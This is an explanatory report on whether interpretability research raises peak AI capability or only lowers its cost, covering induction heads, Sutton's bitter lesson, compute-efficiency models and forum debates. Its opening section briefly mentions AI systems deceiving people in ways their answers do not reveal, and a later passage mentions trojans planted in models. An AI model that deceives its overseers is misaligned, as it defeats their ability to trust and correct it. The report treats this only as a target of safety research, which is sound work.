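# Does interpretability research raise peak AI capability or make existing capability cheaper?

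## What interpretability, capability spillover and the bitter lesson are

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what trained neural networks represent and the steps by which they turn an input into an output. Many researchers in the field hope to make AI systems safer, for instance by catching deception that a system's answers do not reveal. Understanding how a network works may also help engineers build a stronger one or run the same one for less money. A *capability spillover* is a gain in what AI systems can do, or in how cheaply they do it, that results from research done for another purpose.

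People disagree about how much spillover interpretability produces. Those who think it produces little often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton about why AI designs based on human insight tend to lose.

### Reading a network from the inside

A neural network is a long calculation. Its *parameters*, which number in the billions in a large language model, determine how the calculation goes. When a user enters text, the network computes layer after layer of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, and the last layer produces the output. Developers design the training process, but nobody writes the procedure that the parameters end up encoding. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*,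 Dario Amodei describes such systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic.

Interpretability researchers try to recover the procedure afterwards. *Mechanistic* interpretability is the part of the field that matters most here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the label for work that studies a network's internals rather than only its inputs and outputs, and that intervenes on those internals so that researchers can identify causes and not just correlations. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual method as reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test it.

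A network is hard to take apart neuron by neuron. A neuron is one number in a layer's activations, and although a few neurons respond to one recognisable thing, most respond to several unrelated things. The common explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations. If a layer's activations form a list of *d* numbers, *a*, and a feature is a direction *v* in the same space, then the strength of the feature on a given input is the product *a*·*v* = *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*_d*v*_d. Only *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. A network that uses nearly perpendicular directions has room for extra features, but those features interfere with one another somewhat.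 *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) notes that this interference makes the features hard to separate.

The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Anthropic used this tool to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts, which would make this a small fraction. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

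A *circuit* is a group of parts that compute something together. In Amodei's example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. One circuit leads from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

The circuit that comes up most often in arguments about spillover is the *induction head*. It sits in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer handles text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and, a page later, "Mrs" appears again. An induction head makes "Okafor" the likely next word. The process takes two layers, which *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) sets out:

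1. In the first layer, an attention head at "Okafor" looks one token back and records there that "Mrs" came just before.
2. In the second layer, a head at the new "Mrs" searches the text for a token with that record, finds "Okafor" and copies it forward as the prediction.

Ordinary attention heads learn this mechanism during standard training, without anyone designing it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, argues that induction heads play a major role in large models' general ability to pick up patterns from their input text, well beyond literal copying.

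Claims like that need interventions to support them. The simplest is *ablation*, which means switching a part off. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while language models tried to predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but lost most of its accuracy. Switching off an equal number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference, so the drop can be attributed to the loss of the induction heads rather than to damage in general.

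In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as the question about Dallas, and then on a variant about Oakland. A third run repeats the Dallas question, but with one component's activation replaced by the one it had in the Oakland run. If the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento, that component carries information about the state. In *steering*, the researcher turns a feature up or down. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads information off the activations. It shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

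Identifying a mechanism and testing it well does not by itself let researchers control the model. Barez and colleagues stress that an intervention may work in one model and fail in another, and that other parts of a network may compensate for a change. They are concerned with safety, but an engineer who wants a better model has the same problem, because understanding a mechanism does not mean knowing how to improve on it.

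### Training, inference and what they cost

*Training* sets the model's parameters. The network makes predictions on examples, an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce it, and this repeats over an enormous body of data. *Inference* is using the finished model with its parameters fixed. A developer pays for a training run once and for inference on every request. Both use *compute*, which an essay on Econlib (2026) defines as the total computational power, usually counted in arithmetic operations, that goes into training or running a model.

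Several methods for lowering these costs come up repeatedly in this report. *Compression* makes a trained model smaller or cheaper to run, either by removing parts of it (pruning) or by storing its numbers less precisely (quantization). For example, quantizing a model with 70 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks it from 140 gigabytes to 35. *Distillation* trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all of that model's development. The *key-value cache* reduces computation during inference. A language model generates one token at a time and uses all the earlier tokens at every step, so it keeps intermediate results for them in memory instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text and becomes one of the main uses of memory for long inputs.

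Interpretability bears fairly directly on these costs. Sharkey and colleagues count better training and faster inference among the field's goals. Understanding a model's internals might help researchers find steps in its computation that can be skipped without changing its answer, or gaps in a smaller model's knowledge that distillation should fill. It might also help them choose training data. Sharkey and colleagues present most of these as potential savings, not as savings that anyone has measured at scale. These goals also complicate the word "spillover". If a company studies a network's internals to make it run faster, the faster network is the intended result. The term fits when the gain comes from work that someone did for safety or out of curiosity, but researchers can have mixed motives for a single paper.

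### Three routes from interpretability to capability

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) give the most useful account of how the gains arise. Their post for researchers deciding what to release, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, distinguishes three routes.

On the first route, *direct insight*, the improvement comes from the interpretability work itself. A researcher might redesign part of a network to make it easier to read and find that the new version also performs better. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case of this. Their closest example was a paper that made a network more interpretable with almost no loss of performance.

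The second route is *motivation*, where an interpretability finding prompts someone else to have the useful idea. They did have examples of this in two papers on improving language models. Both papers cited the work on induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed it. The finding described what existing models do, and the capability researchers then designed something new with that description in mind.

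The third route is *faster iteration*. Suppose a team is adjusting a model to learn some concept. A tool that reliably detects whether the model has learned it would let the team check each attempt quickly and discard failures early. The team would finish the model sooner, even though none of the ideas in the final model would come from the tool.

These routes leave different amounts of evidence. A direct insight should come with a measured result in the original paper. When a paper motivates later work, the later work cites it, but the citation doesn't prove that the later authors would have missed the idea without it. Faster iteration may leave no public evidence, since companies seldom report which internal tools saved them time. A count of known cases will therefore tend to miss faster iteration, even if its effect is large.

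Hobbhahn and Chan judged in 2023 that interpretability had been responsible for very few capability gains that would not have happened otherwise. They wrote that most advances came from high-level insights together with trial and error. This did not reassure them much, because they thought the usefulness of interpretability for capability probably rises with its usefulness for safety, so the short list of cases might only mean that the field was still immature. They also expected a few findings to matter far more than the rest, which makes a run of harmless publications weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Stephen Casper, who contributed an opinion to the same post, argued instead that in most existing examples, making a model more interpretable makes it less capable.

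The three routes sort findings by how they reach capability work, not by what effect they have on it. Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a breakthrough on superposition that leads to architectures needing a tenth of the compute. A commenter under the post worries about a smaller effect, that interpretability might help developers quantize a network better and so run it faster. Other participants have in mind insights that make much more powerful systems possible. All of these count as capability spillover, and participants move between them mostly without saying so.

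### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this to the continued exponential fall in the cost per unit of computation, a generalised form of Moore's law. During a single research project, the available computation looks roughly constant, so building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

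He supports this with four histories. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to exploit human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using knowledge of the game to avoid search, but this proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search effectively at scale. Learning from self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, was also very important in Go.

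In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical programs that did much more computation beat programs with knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later continued this shift from human knowledge to computation. Early computer vision systems looked for edges, simple geometric solids or features that researchers had specified by hand. Modern networks drop these methods and keep only convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and certain kinds of invariance, and they perform much better.

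Sutton says the winning methods all rely on search and learning, the two classes of method that seem to keep improving however much computation they receive. In the pattern he describes, researchers first try to build their own knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but in the long run it reaches a plateau and even holds back further progress. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. Sutton expects the pattern to continue because the contents of minds are endlessly complex. He concludes that developers should build in only the methods a system needs to discover that complexity for itself, not what they have already discovered.

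Sutton argues from historical cases that he picked as the most prominent, and he offers no measurements. He describes the conflict between using human knowledge and using computation as a tendency. The two "need not run counter to each other", he writes, but in practice they compete for researchers' time, and the knowledge tends to complicate the methods. Later events have mostly supported him. The Econlib essay cites AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go without human openings or strategy, and the GPT-3 family of language models, whose gains followed scale more reliably than clever architecture. According to that essay, scaling probably can't go on without limit, because energy and data are finite, and further progress will probably depend on efficiency and human insight as well. A reader objects in a comment that searching for better general learning methods does not refute Sutton. The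 objection is fair, because he opposes building in the contents of knowledge but welcomes better ways of acquiring it.

The *bitter lesson reply* is that interpretability findings will add little to capability, because designs based on insight lose to general methods that use more computation. But spillover can either raise the peak, meaning the best performance that any system reaches, or make it cheaper to match performance that some system has already reached. An argument that spillover won't raise the peak may not rule out this second effect.

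## How to tell a higher frontier from a lower cost

Hobbhahn and Chan imagine a breakthrough architecture that needs a tenth of the compute. A lab that adopted it could cut its training bill by nine tenths, or spend as much as before and train a better model than anyone has yet built. Because the choice is the lab's, calling the finding "more efficient" does not establish whether its spillover is a lower cost or a higher frontier. Classifying findings requires working out what a change in efficiency does at different budgets, including the largest.

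### One shift in the curve, two effects

The most useful model for making this distinction was first applied to training data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) examined the intuition that large technology companies would lose their advantage over smaller rivals if machine learning needed less data. They wrote a system's performance *p* as a function of the quantity of training data *d*, so that *p* = *f*(*d*). They assumed that more data always improves performance and that, past some point, each addition helps less than the one before. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) applied the same reasoning to money, with *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the investment in training compute and *p* is something directly measurable, such as a model's error on test data.

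That function combines two conversions. Hardware turns dollars into arithmetic operations, and the training method turns operations into performance. Both have improved, and the cost of a given result has fallen fast. For example, Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. An interpretability finding would mostly affect the second conversion, by changing the training method.

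Performance rises with investment, and a better training method shifts this curve upward. A given level of performance then costs less, which Tucker and colleagues named the *access effect* because more actors can afford that level. A given budget also buys higher performance, which is the *performance effect*.

A short proof shows why a higher frontier and a lower cost occur together. Let *f*(*i*) be the old method's performance at budget *i*, and let *g*(*i*) be the budget the old method needs to match the new method's performance at budget *i*. The new method's performance is then *f*(*g*(*i*)), which is better than the old method's at every budget where *g*(*i*) > *i*.

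- Because *f* always rises, *f*(*g*(*i*)) > *f*(*i*). The same budget buys more performance.
- If *g* is continuous, some budget *i*′ slightly smaller than *i* still has *g*(*i*′) ≥ *i*. A developer can therefore reach the old performance *f*(*i*) while spending less.

A finding is *frontier-advancing* if it raises the best performance reachable at the largest budgets, and *cost-reducing* if it lowers the cost of reaching an existing level of performance or of running a model at that level. A single improvement in training can be both.

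The shape of *g* at the top of the range matters a good deal, though. Tucker and colleagues discuss two simple forms. In one, *g*(*i*) = *a*·*i*, and the finding makes every budget behave as if it were *a* times as large. This factor is the *compute multiplier*. In the other, *g*(*i*) = *i* + *c*, and the finding adds the same amount to every budget. They suggest this form for transfer learning, where a system reuses what it learned from another task. If *c* is 1,000 units, a budget of 100 behaves like one eleven times as large, but a budget of 100,000 gains only 1 percent. The developer with the larger budget also gets a performance effect, but one too small to notice.

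Pilz and colleagues illustrate the ordinary case with three actors whose budgets stay constant: a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to reach the performance threshold at which some capability appears. The company reaches it next, and eventually the individual does, by which time the large investor is well beyond it. The same improvements therefore give the large investor new capabilities (the performance effect) and give the smaller actors access to older ones (the access effect). This assumes that everyone can use the improvements. If a lab keeps a finding to itself, it gets the performance effect without widening access for others.

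The pattern also weakens near a performance ceiling, where the leader stops pulling ahead and others catch up. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better method can hardly raise the best score, although it can still make that score cheaper to reach.

Pilz and colleagues model only training efficiency. A method that makes a trained model cheaper to run doesn't move any point on their curve, so the cost of each query has to be counted separately.

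### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a model's error is *C*^−0.1, where *C* is the training budget in arbitrary units. A small developer has 100 units and a large one has 100,000, the largest budget anyone has, so the frontier is an error of 0.316. The table compares three findings. The first multiplies every developer's effective budget by four. The second multiplies it by *C*^0.1, so larger budgets gain more. The third compresses the trained model so that it costs a quarter as much to run, with no loss of accuracy.

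| | Error at budget 100 | Error at budget 100,000 | Training cost of reaching 0.316 | Cost per query, large developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.631 | 0.316 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Uniform 4x multiplier | 0.549 | 0.275 | 25,000 | 1 |
| Multiplier of *C*^0.1 | 0.603 | 0.282 | about 35,100 | 1 |
| 4x compression | 0.631 | 0.316 | 100,000 | 0.25 |

The uniform multiplier lowers both developers' error by 13 percent. It lowers the frontier error to 0.275, which would have required 400,000 units under the old method. It also lets a developer with 25,000 units reach an error that previously required the largest budget. The small developer is still far from the old frontier.

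The growing gain is worth 1.58x to the small developer and 3.16x to the large one. Error becomes *C*^−0.11, so the curve gets steeper as well as moving. The multiplier at a fixed budget also differs from the saving at a fixed error, which can confuse comparisons between papers. At a budget of 100,000 the multiplier is 3.16, but the budget needed to reach the old error of 0.316 falls by a factor of only 2.85, because a developer who spends less also receives a smaller multiplier. The two figures are equal when the gain is uniform.

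The uniform gain is better at both of these budgets. The other gain becomes better above about 1.05 million units, where *C*^0.1 exceeds 4. A researcher who compared the two methods at a budget of 100 units would therefore rank them wrongly for a developer with a budget of ten million.

Compression leaves both training curves unchanged. The large developer can serve four times as many queries for the same money, but the quality of the answers stays the same. The frontier rises only if the developer spends the saving on something that improves the answers.

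### Catching up and moving ahead

In the example we know both curves in full, but for real systems we see only data points from released models. These points are much better evidence for one kind of progress than for the other.

*Catch-up progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some system already has. To measure it, a researcher picks a benchmark score, finds the first model to reach it, and tracks the least training compute that later models use to match it. This requires only release dates, scores and estimates of training compute, although developers often keep the compute secret.

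Progress at the frontier is harder to measure. It requires comparing today's best models with the ones developers would have built with today's budgets and older methods, which nobody trained. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example that we cannot learn from records of existing models how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the techniques of its time. Researchers usually estimate such results with a scaling experiment, in which they train small models with the old method at several budgets, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to budgets at which nobody used that method.

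Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on the leading model's outputs and already know that the target is attainable. According to Epoch AI, if the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ operations, distillation moves the curve to the left, since developers can reach existing capabilities with fewer operations, but it does not give them higher capabilities for the same 10²⁵ operations. The lower cost therefore doesn't imply a higher frontier, because *g*(*i*) > *i* holds for the smaller budgets but not for the largest.

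Catch-up figures also reflect differences between labs. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that this pace, sustained for a year, would be an improvement of 5¹², or about 244 million times. It doubts that the figure comes from progress in methods. One lab may instead have used far more compute than it needed.

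A fall in the cost of an old capability is therefore only indirect evidence about the frontier. In the worked example, an observer who saw only that the cost of reaching an error of 0.316 had dropped from 100,000 to 25,000 could not tell whether the best error was now 0.275 or still 0.316.

### Gains that grow with the budget

Much of the research on AI progress has assumed that a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at every budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on language models. A previous study had estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the paper tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

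They began with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one design choice at a time for an alternative, retrained the model, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same *loss*, the standard measure of error in predicting the next token. (Researchers call this ablation too, although here it involves retraining the model.) The design choices were ordinary engineering components:

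- A newer activation function, the nonlinear step inside the network, was worth 1.17x.
- A newer way of encoding word order was worth 1.44x.
- Moving the normalisation step, which keeps activations in a workable range, was worth 1.87x.
- The now standard rule for adjusting parameters, AdamW, was worth 1.67x over the older stochastic gradient descent.
- Different schedules for the size of those adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

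Multiplying these separate estimates overstated the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components. The multiplied estimates predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Removing one modern component at a time can exaggerate its value in the same way. A newly reported 1.5x gain will probably be somewhat smaller in a system that already contains many other improvements.

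Gundlach and colleagues next varied the compute budget, training families of modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs, the long short-term memory networks that language researchers used before transformers. The transformers ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Text is never fully predictable, so the researchers subtracted a fixed floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted the remainder to a power of compute, the same form as the *C*^−0.1 in the worked example. The fitted exponents were −0.093 for the modern transformer, −0.089 for the retro one and −0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformer curves are almost parallel, so the post-2017 components give about the same advantage at any budget in the tested range. The LSTM curve is clearly flatter, and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a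 harder one.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a recipe for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data, and it put most of any increase into the model. The "Chinchilla" recipe of 2022 increases both equally. Gundlach and colleagues took the newer recipe as correct and calculated how much the older one wastes. They found that the gain from switching also grows at large budgets, though it stays below tenfold across much of the range that developers now use.

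Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. At that budget, the move from LSTMs to transformers gave a gain of 352x, the better division of compute between model size and data gave 3.7x, and the improvements that are uniform across scales gave about 2.6x, for a total of roughly 3,360x. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms. In powers of ten, the first two gains, which grow with scale, contribute 2.55 and 0.57 out of a total of 3.53, or 88 percent together. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, reported 91 percent in its summary of an earlier version, which extrapolated to a larger budget of 2 × 10²³ operations. At a small budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the whole period's progress may amount to only about 20x, which Gundlach and colleagues note is less than the 32x that Moore's law would give in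 ten years.

The 88 percent figure is less certain than its precision suggests. Epoch AI objects that the experiments stop around five orders of magnitude short of the compute budgets they are supposed to explain. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the slopes by changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction. The gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x when they held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and from 17x to over 2,000,000x when they did not. The qualitative result is more reliable, because the two growing gains made up most of the progress in every variant.

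It may even be too cautious. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) considers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from this design as a constant 2x, based on earlier literature. Forethought cites two other studies, one estimating 7x at 10²² operations and the other 20x at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain increases with the compute budget.

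Gains can also shrink as compute grows. Forethought describes a paper which found that filtering low-quality text out of training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, suggest that this is because a small model has little capacity, so its developers must choose its data carefully, whereas a large model can learn what is useful even from a lot of mediocre text. An interpretability finding that improves the choice of training data might likewise help developers with small budgets a lot and the leading labs hardly at all.

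### Four questions to ask of a finding

Four questions follow from all this, and a reader can put them to any paper that reports a gain:

1. What did the researchers hold fixed?
2. Does the best score at the largest budget rise?
3. Does the gain survive, or grow, as the budget grows?
4. Does the method need a stronger model to exist already?

None of them works mechanically, and each has known ways of going wrong.

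What a study shows depends on what the researchers held fixed. If they reached the same score with less training compute, they have shown a cost reduction, and a performance effect may come with it. If they kept the same training budget and the score rose, they have shown a performance effect at that budget, which may be far below the largest training budgets. If they made a finished model cheaper to run at the same accuracy, they have changed only the cost per query.

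A comparison can mislead when it leaves out a quantity that changed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate text before answering, was equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute. Those models also cost much more to run, so comparing training compute alone makes them look more efficient than they are. A comparison can also understate a gain. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so counting operations misses the savings. Patel and Han likewise note that their training comparisons miss an attention design in Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, that shrinks the key-value cache.

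The baseline needs the same scrutiny, and a claim about the frontier needs a comparison with the best current method. Researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found that the gap becomes very small with well-chosen settings. An untuned baseline can therefore produce an efficiency multiplier on its own. An old baseline can also make a constant gain look like a growing one. When Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers with LSTMs, efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year, but the same series shows a constant 2x gain over ordinary transformers.

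The best score at the largest budget is the most direct test of whether a finding advances the frontier. Few papers can pass it, because few researchers can afford a run at that scale. The comparison has to be with the best system of any size, so a new record among models of one size does not count.

If a benchmark's best systems already get 98 percent, a much better model can add two points at most, so the score can hide a real advance. Tucker and colleagues argue that improvements close to a ceiling may still be valuable, for instance because a very reliable system can feed its output into other systems. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 98 to 99 percent raises the task's success rate from 82 to 90 percent. A reader who sees a flat score near the ceiling should therefore look for a harder test before concluding that the finding only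 lowers costs.

Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with general ability. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, trained mostly on unselected web pages, with the newer Qwen3, whose training included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at benchmarks. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would easily win on obscure forum posts from 2008, though nobody tests for that and he agrees that nobody should. Part of the measured gap still reflects what the developers trained for, so it helps to check whether a reported gain appears on tasks they did not prepare for.

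**Gains at scale.** Researchers need results at several compute budgets, with both methods tuned at each one, to tell whether a gain stays constant, grows or shrinks with scale. A multiplier becomes less meaningful the further a paper extrapolates, as the range from 485x to 35,860x shows.

A more basic problem is that small experiments can miss the value of changes that matter mainly in large training runs. Patel and Han trained combinations of model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 on budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data accounted for a 12x gain and better model design for 3.7x. They warn against concluding that design mattered little. Many design changes stop a large training run from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that may never arise in a small run. Such a change might show a multiplier of about 1 in every test researchers can afford and yet make the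 largest runs possible. At that scale there may be no finite multiplier, because the old method cannot reach the new performance with any amount of compute.

A modest result at small scale is therefore compatible with a large effect at the frontier or with none. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility that some methods do harm at small scale and help at large scale. Readers can fairly ask how a method's advantage changes with scale. If it has shrunk with every increase, the case for a frontier effect is weak.

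**Dependence on a stronger model.** When a method works by copying a stronger model's outputs, the capability it delivers already exists, so the finding is cost-reducing however much the smaller model improves. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. Epoch AI observes that such figures usually cover only the smaller model's training. The saving is real for someone who already has the teacher, but it is little guide to what reaching that performance from scratch would cost.

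A technique that depends on another model can still raise the frontier. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was partly a distillation of GPT-4.5, a general-purpose model from the same company. If so, distillation contributed to one of the best systems of its time, because OpenAI combined what it copied with new training. A technique that needs no stronger model may also only lower costs. Pruning, for example, needs only the model being pruned and normally produces a cheaper version of it.

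## Which kind of spillover the bitter lesson reply covers

The bitter lesson reply usually comes up when someone worries about a particular finding. In 2023, members of an AI safety forum argued over H3, a language model design whose developers had drawn on research into induction heads. Some took H3 as a sign that interpretability speeds up capability research. One participant replied that authors had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that, as far as the participant knew, none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or persisted with scaling. The participant attributed this to the bitter lesson, which they said applies to almost every attempt to build additional structure into a neural network.

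### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. As compute grows, almost every attempt to build extra structure into a neural network loses to a plainer design that uses the additional compute.
2. When an interpretability finding influences capability research, it does so by suggesting extra structure.
3. So far, no advance credited to interpretability has gone into a state-of-the-art model or kept its advantage at larger scale.
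4. Future findings will resemble past ones.
5. Therefore interpretability will add little to capability.

Only the claims about extra structure and about the record come from the original exchange. The other two premises are assumptions that connect those claims to the conclusion. The lesson applies to interpretability only if interpretability works by suggesting structure. If future findings might differ from past ones, the record is evidence about little beyond the years up to 2023.

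The word "almost" also allows for a few added structures that succeed. When someone asked which had survived besides attention, the same participant named skip connections (paths that carry a layer's input past it unchanged), layer normalisation and improved encodings of word order, all of which are ordinary parts of today's language models. So the lesson, as this participant used it, is a claim about how often added structure fails.

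The participant did not conclude that researchers can safely publish everything. Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that a run of harmless findings is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. If ten findings each inspired a new design, and each design independently had a 26 percent chance of success, all ten would still fail about one time in twenty. Ten failures in a row therefore can't rule out an occasional large success.

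### A yardstick of peak performance

Others defend the conclusion from the field's record rather than from the bitter lesson. Dan H, a machine learning researcher who comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that transparency research, his term for much the same field, has so far not affected general capabilities. He distrusts common sense about deep learning, where he finds some results unintelligible even in hindsight, and wants to settle the question by experiment. He would check whether a line of research improves the safety property it targets, then whether it also improves an indicator of general capability. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, does well on this test because it improves our understanding of trojans, and he doesn't see it making models better at coding or giving them new general skills.

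Participants in related debates have set similar standards. One challenged the other side to name a substantial advance in the state of the art that transparency research had decisively influenced, and suggested measuring general capability by downstream accuracy, meaning scores on practical tasks. Another denied that anyone had used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise.

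All of these standards except the last, which is loose enough to include a large saving, measure how good a model is, and several concern only the best models. Suppose a researcher uses a map of a network's circuits to remove half of its parameters without changing its accuracy. The smaller model would not set a record, and Dan H's check for general capability would find no improvement, because the model codes exactly as well as before. But anyone running it would need about half as much memory for its parameters.

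The 2023 debate began with H3, a design intended largely to reduce computation. The computation for ordinary attention grows as *n*² for a text of *n* tokens. H3 replaces most of the attention with a component whose computation grows as *n* log *n*, so doubling the length of a long text slightly more than doubles that component's computation instead of quadrupling it. The participant who invoked the bitter lesson nevertheless judged such designs by whether they had been adopted in the best models.

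That is a fairly reasonable way to judge a saving. The companies with the best models spend heavily on compute and would adopt a cheaper design that worked. If they have ignored one for years, it probably doesn't work as well as its inventors claimed. The participant who denied any major contribution took this attitude to alternatives to standard attention, expecting them to disappoint until someone proved otherwise. That participant also warned against treating the paper that introduces a technique as the main evidence that it works.

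But the companies' behaviour is informative only about savings they would want and outsiders could see them adopt. It is weak evidence about methods that help mainly at small budgets. It is also weak evidence about methods a company uses privately to serve its models more cheaply, since customers don't see the engineering behind the price. In the same exchange, someone asked how outsiders would even know whether a training improvement drew on interpretability research.

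Influence can also be too diffuse to trace. Another participant pointed to Chris Olah's work, which shaped how many people think about neural networks and so probably improved their decisions about capabilities. The sceptic doubted that the most important intuitions came from interpretability, but agreed that such influence is very hard to attribute. If it exists, a search for state-of-the-art models that clearly drew on interpretability will miss it, whether it raised performance or lowered costs.

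The worry that prompted this exchange was partly about cost. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a forum post, compares interpretability to the rocketry of the space race, which served both the moon landing and nuclear missiles. Its author fears that partly understanding how a network works would let leading labs notice inefficiencies inside their models and give them better tools for evaluating capability advances. A lab that removes an inefficiency may get a better model, a cheaper one or both, and an answer about state-of-the-art performance doesn't address the reduction in cost.

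### Three ways to extend the reply to cost

Sutton concedes that human knowledge helps while computation stays constant. This is one obstacle for a defender of the reply who extends the lesson from performance to cost. Many questions about cost concern people whose computation is constant, or nearly so, for the period that matters to them, such as a university group with a fixed grant or a company that wants to serve its existing model on machines it already owns. They do not yet have the additional computation that Sutton expects to outweigh human insight.

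Such savings matter for who can afford a capability and when, because cheaper hardware can take years to match them, though the defender might answer that it soon makes them irrelevant. Suppose a finding cuts the cost of a capability by a factor *s*, while the price of computation halves every *T* years. Cheaper hardware alone matches that saving after *T* log₂ *s* years. If the price halves every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, a fourfold saving puts its users four years ahead. The tenfold saving that Hobbhahn and Chan imagine puts them between six and seven years ahead.

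Cheaper hardware doesn't cancel the saving either. After four years, someone who never adopted the fourfold finding pays a quarter of the original cost, and someone who still uses it pays a sixteenth. The advantage disappears only if it shrinks as models grow, or if developers move to a new design in which the finding no longer works. Developers did change designs in Sutton's histories, and rules about the human vocal tract were of little use to a speech recogniser that learned from data. To show that savings usually disappear too, a defender of the reply would have to follow a set of them through later generations of models, measuring what each is still worth at each size and checking whether developers still use it. Some loss is likely, since Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements are worth less together than their separate estimates imply.

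*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, another forum post, disputes a parallel argument that advancing capabilities matters little if others would do the same work shortly afterwards. It says the downsides are much larger than they may appear. A saving that hardware will match in four years raises the same issue, because it brings cheap access forward by four years. Whether that is harmless depends on what people do with the capability in the meantime, not only on how long that period is.

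Another way to extend the argument is to claim that general methods also work better for compression. These methods search for or train a smaller model without relying on any understanding of what the original's parts do, whereas insight-based methods use that understanding to decide which parts to remove. General methods are plausibly better because they rely on the search and learning that Sutton recommends, but only compression experiments can show whether they are.

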